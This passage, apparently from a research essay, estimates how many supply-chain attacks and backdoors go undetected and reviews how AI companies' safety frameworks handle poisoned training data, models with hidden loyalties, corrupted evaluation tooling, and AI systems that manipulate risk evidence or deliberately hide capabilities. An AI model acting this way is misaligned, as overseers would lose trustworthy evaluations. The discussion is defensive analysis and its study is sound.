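It is tempting to conclude that attackers usually make a mistake. But an attacker who makes no mistake does not appear in the table. If defenders have found D attacks and each attack has the same chance p of discovery, the expected total is:

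N = D / p

Suppose that D is 10. If p is 90%, there were about 11 attacks and defenders missed one, but if p is 10%, there were about 100 and they missed 90. The ten known cases look the same either way, so studying them more closely cannot reveal p. p also varies between attacks, and the most careful attackers are the least likely to appear in the sample.

Two teams could estimate how many backdoors a piece of software contains by searching it independently. If one team finds 20 backdoors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the first team found 10 of the second team's 15. This suggests that the first team finds about two thirds of all the backdoors, so the total is about 30. The calculation assumes that a backdoor found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If both teams miss the same well-hidden backdoors, the estimate is too low.

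Auditors could also examine packages chosen at random. If 1% of packages had backdoors, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of containing none. A clean sample would therefore be fairly good evidence that the share is below 1%, provided that the auditors would recognise a backdoor. But a share below 1% could still mean many backdoors, because 1% of the Python packages in the *PyPitfall* study is nearly 3,800.

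The most direct way to estimate p, the probability that defenders find an attack, is to plant harmless attacks and count how many they find. Karger and Schell's trap door in Multics was a trial of this kind. A single trial gives only a rough estimate of p, but the long delay before anyone found the trap door suggested that p could be low.

### What AI safety frameworks cover

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they track and the safeguards they will add as their models become more capable. Most of the triggers for adding safeguards are *capability thresholds*. For example, a company may promise stronger protections once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

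#### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. For each threshold, the policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

| Hazard | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
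| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply-chain routes | General security controls, with no separate item for suppliers | Central control of third-party applications and software updates |
| Tampered training data | Logs of AI development, searched for data that conflict with the published principles for its models | A strong argument that nobody has trained models to have dangerous goals |
| Compromised insiders | The same logs, searched for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems | Restrictions or monitoring that cover everyone up to the chief executive |

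The policy therefore explicitly covers insiders and training data. It refers directly to third-party software only once, where it describes control of updates as a precaution against the theft of model weights. A separate recommendation to prevent unauthorised modification would cover an attacker who altered a model through a corrupted update.

The search for bad training data might find documents that openly encourage deception, but it would probably miss the number lists from the subliminal learning experiments, because a list of numbers does not conflict with any principle. Anthropic also plans to use AI to analyse the logs, which would make the analysing model another trusted component. The policy describes a related danger, that AI systems might be able to manipulate the evidence once they do much of the research behind a risk assessment.

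Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its main claims that "threat modeling is sufficient" and that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. The second claim presumably covers models that somebody has given a hidden loyalty, so Anthropic has considered this hazard and judged it small.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. A corrupted library would not by itself move a model from one level to the other. The April 2025 version instead addresses supply chains through its safeguards, listing secure development and supply-chain measures among the security controls.

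OpenAI has been revising the framework. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two recent reasons for concern: the security incident involving Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. That expense will create constant pressure to decide that some systems do not need monitoring.

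The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework is also based on capability levels, and its security measures mainly address the theft of model weights. It predates the 2026 attacks on AI companies' suppliers, so it is weak evidence of the company's present defences.

### Will AI hazards escape the listed triggers?

One reason to expect this is that a company's capability threshold works only if the test results are right. The results depend on the test software, the training data, the model's behaviour during the test and often on other models that grade the answers. If someone has corrupted one of these, the company may record a low score and never add the safeguards that a higher score would have triggered. Something similar happened at TanStack, where the attestations named the correct workflow but the packages were malicious.

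People had described most of these attacks beforehand, often years earlier, but the descriptions did not lead to working defences. An AI company may likewise list poisoned data as a hazard but make nobody responsible for it and have no test that would detect it.

These cases, however, come from a list of failures. Nobody compiles a comparable list of attacks that a threat model anticipated and a defence stopped, so the cases cannot show how often listed triggers fail. Capability thresholds also have an advantage over lists of attack routes, because they depend on what a model can do, however it gained the ability. Astra's cyber abilities drew attention through a threshold that OpenAI had defined in advance.

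The frameworks are also only part of each company's defences. After the Axios incident, OpenAI introduced release delays and stricter handling of credentials as ordinary security work, without waiting for a model to reach a threshold. Companies can also revise a framework much faster than the computer industry found an answer to Thompson's compiler. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though frequent revision can weaken commitments as well as fill gaps.

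Another difference is that some faults in AI models are accidental. Software attackers look for whatever defenders are not watching, so their attacks cluster there. Accidental faults have no such pattern, so ordinary testing has a better chance of finding them. The comparison with software is therefore closest for hazards that involve an adversary, such as a government that poisons training data, an employee who alters a model, or a model that deliberately hides what it can do.

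For those hazards, the cases give good reason to expect some gaps but no way to estimate how many. Planted tests could help estimate the number. One team could give a model a hidden loyalty, or slip an altered library into a training run, and see whether the company's normal checks detect the change. Anthropic already plans to test its auditing methods with adversarial exercises. The results would be most informative if the people running the checks did not know about the test.
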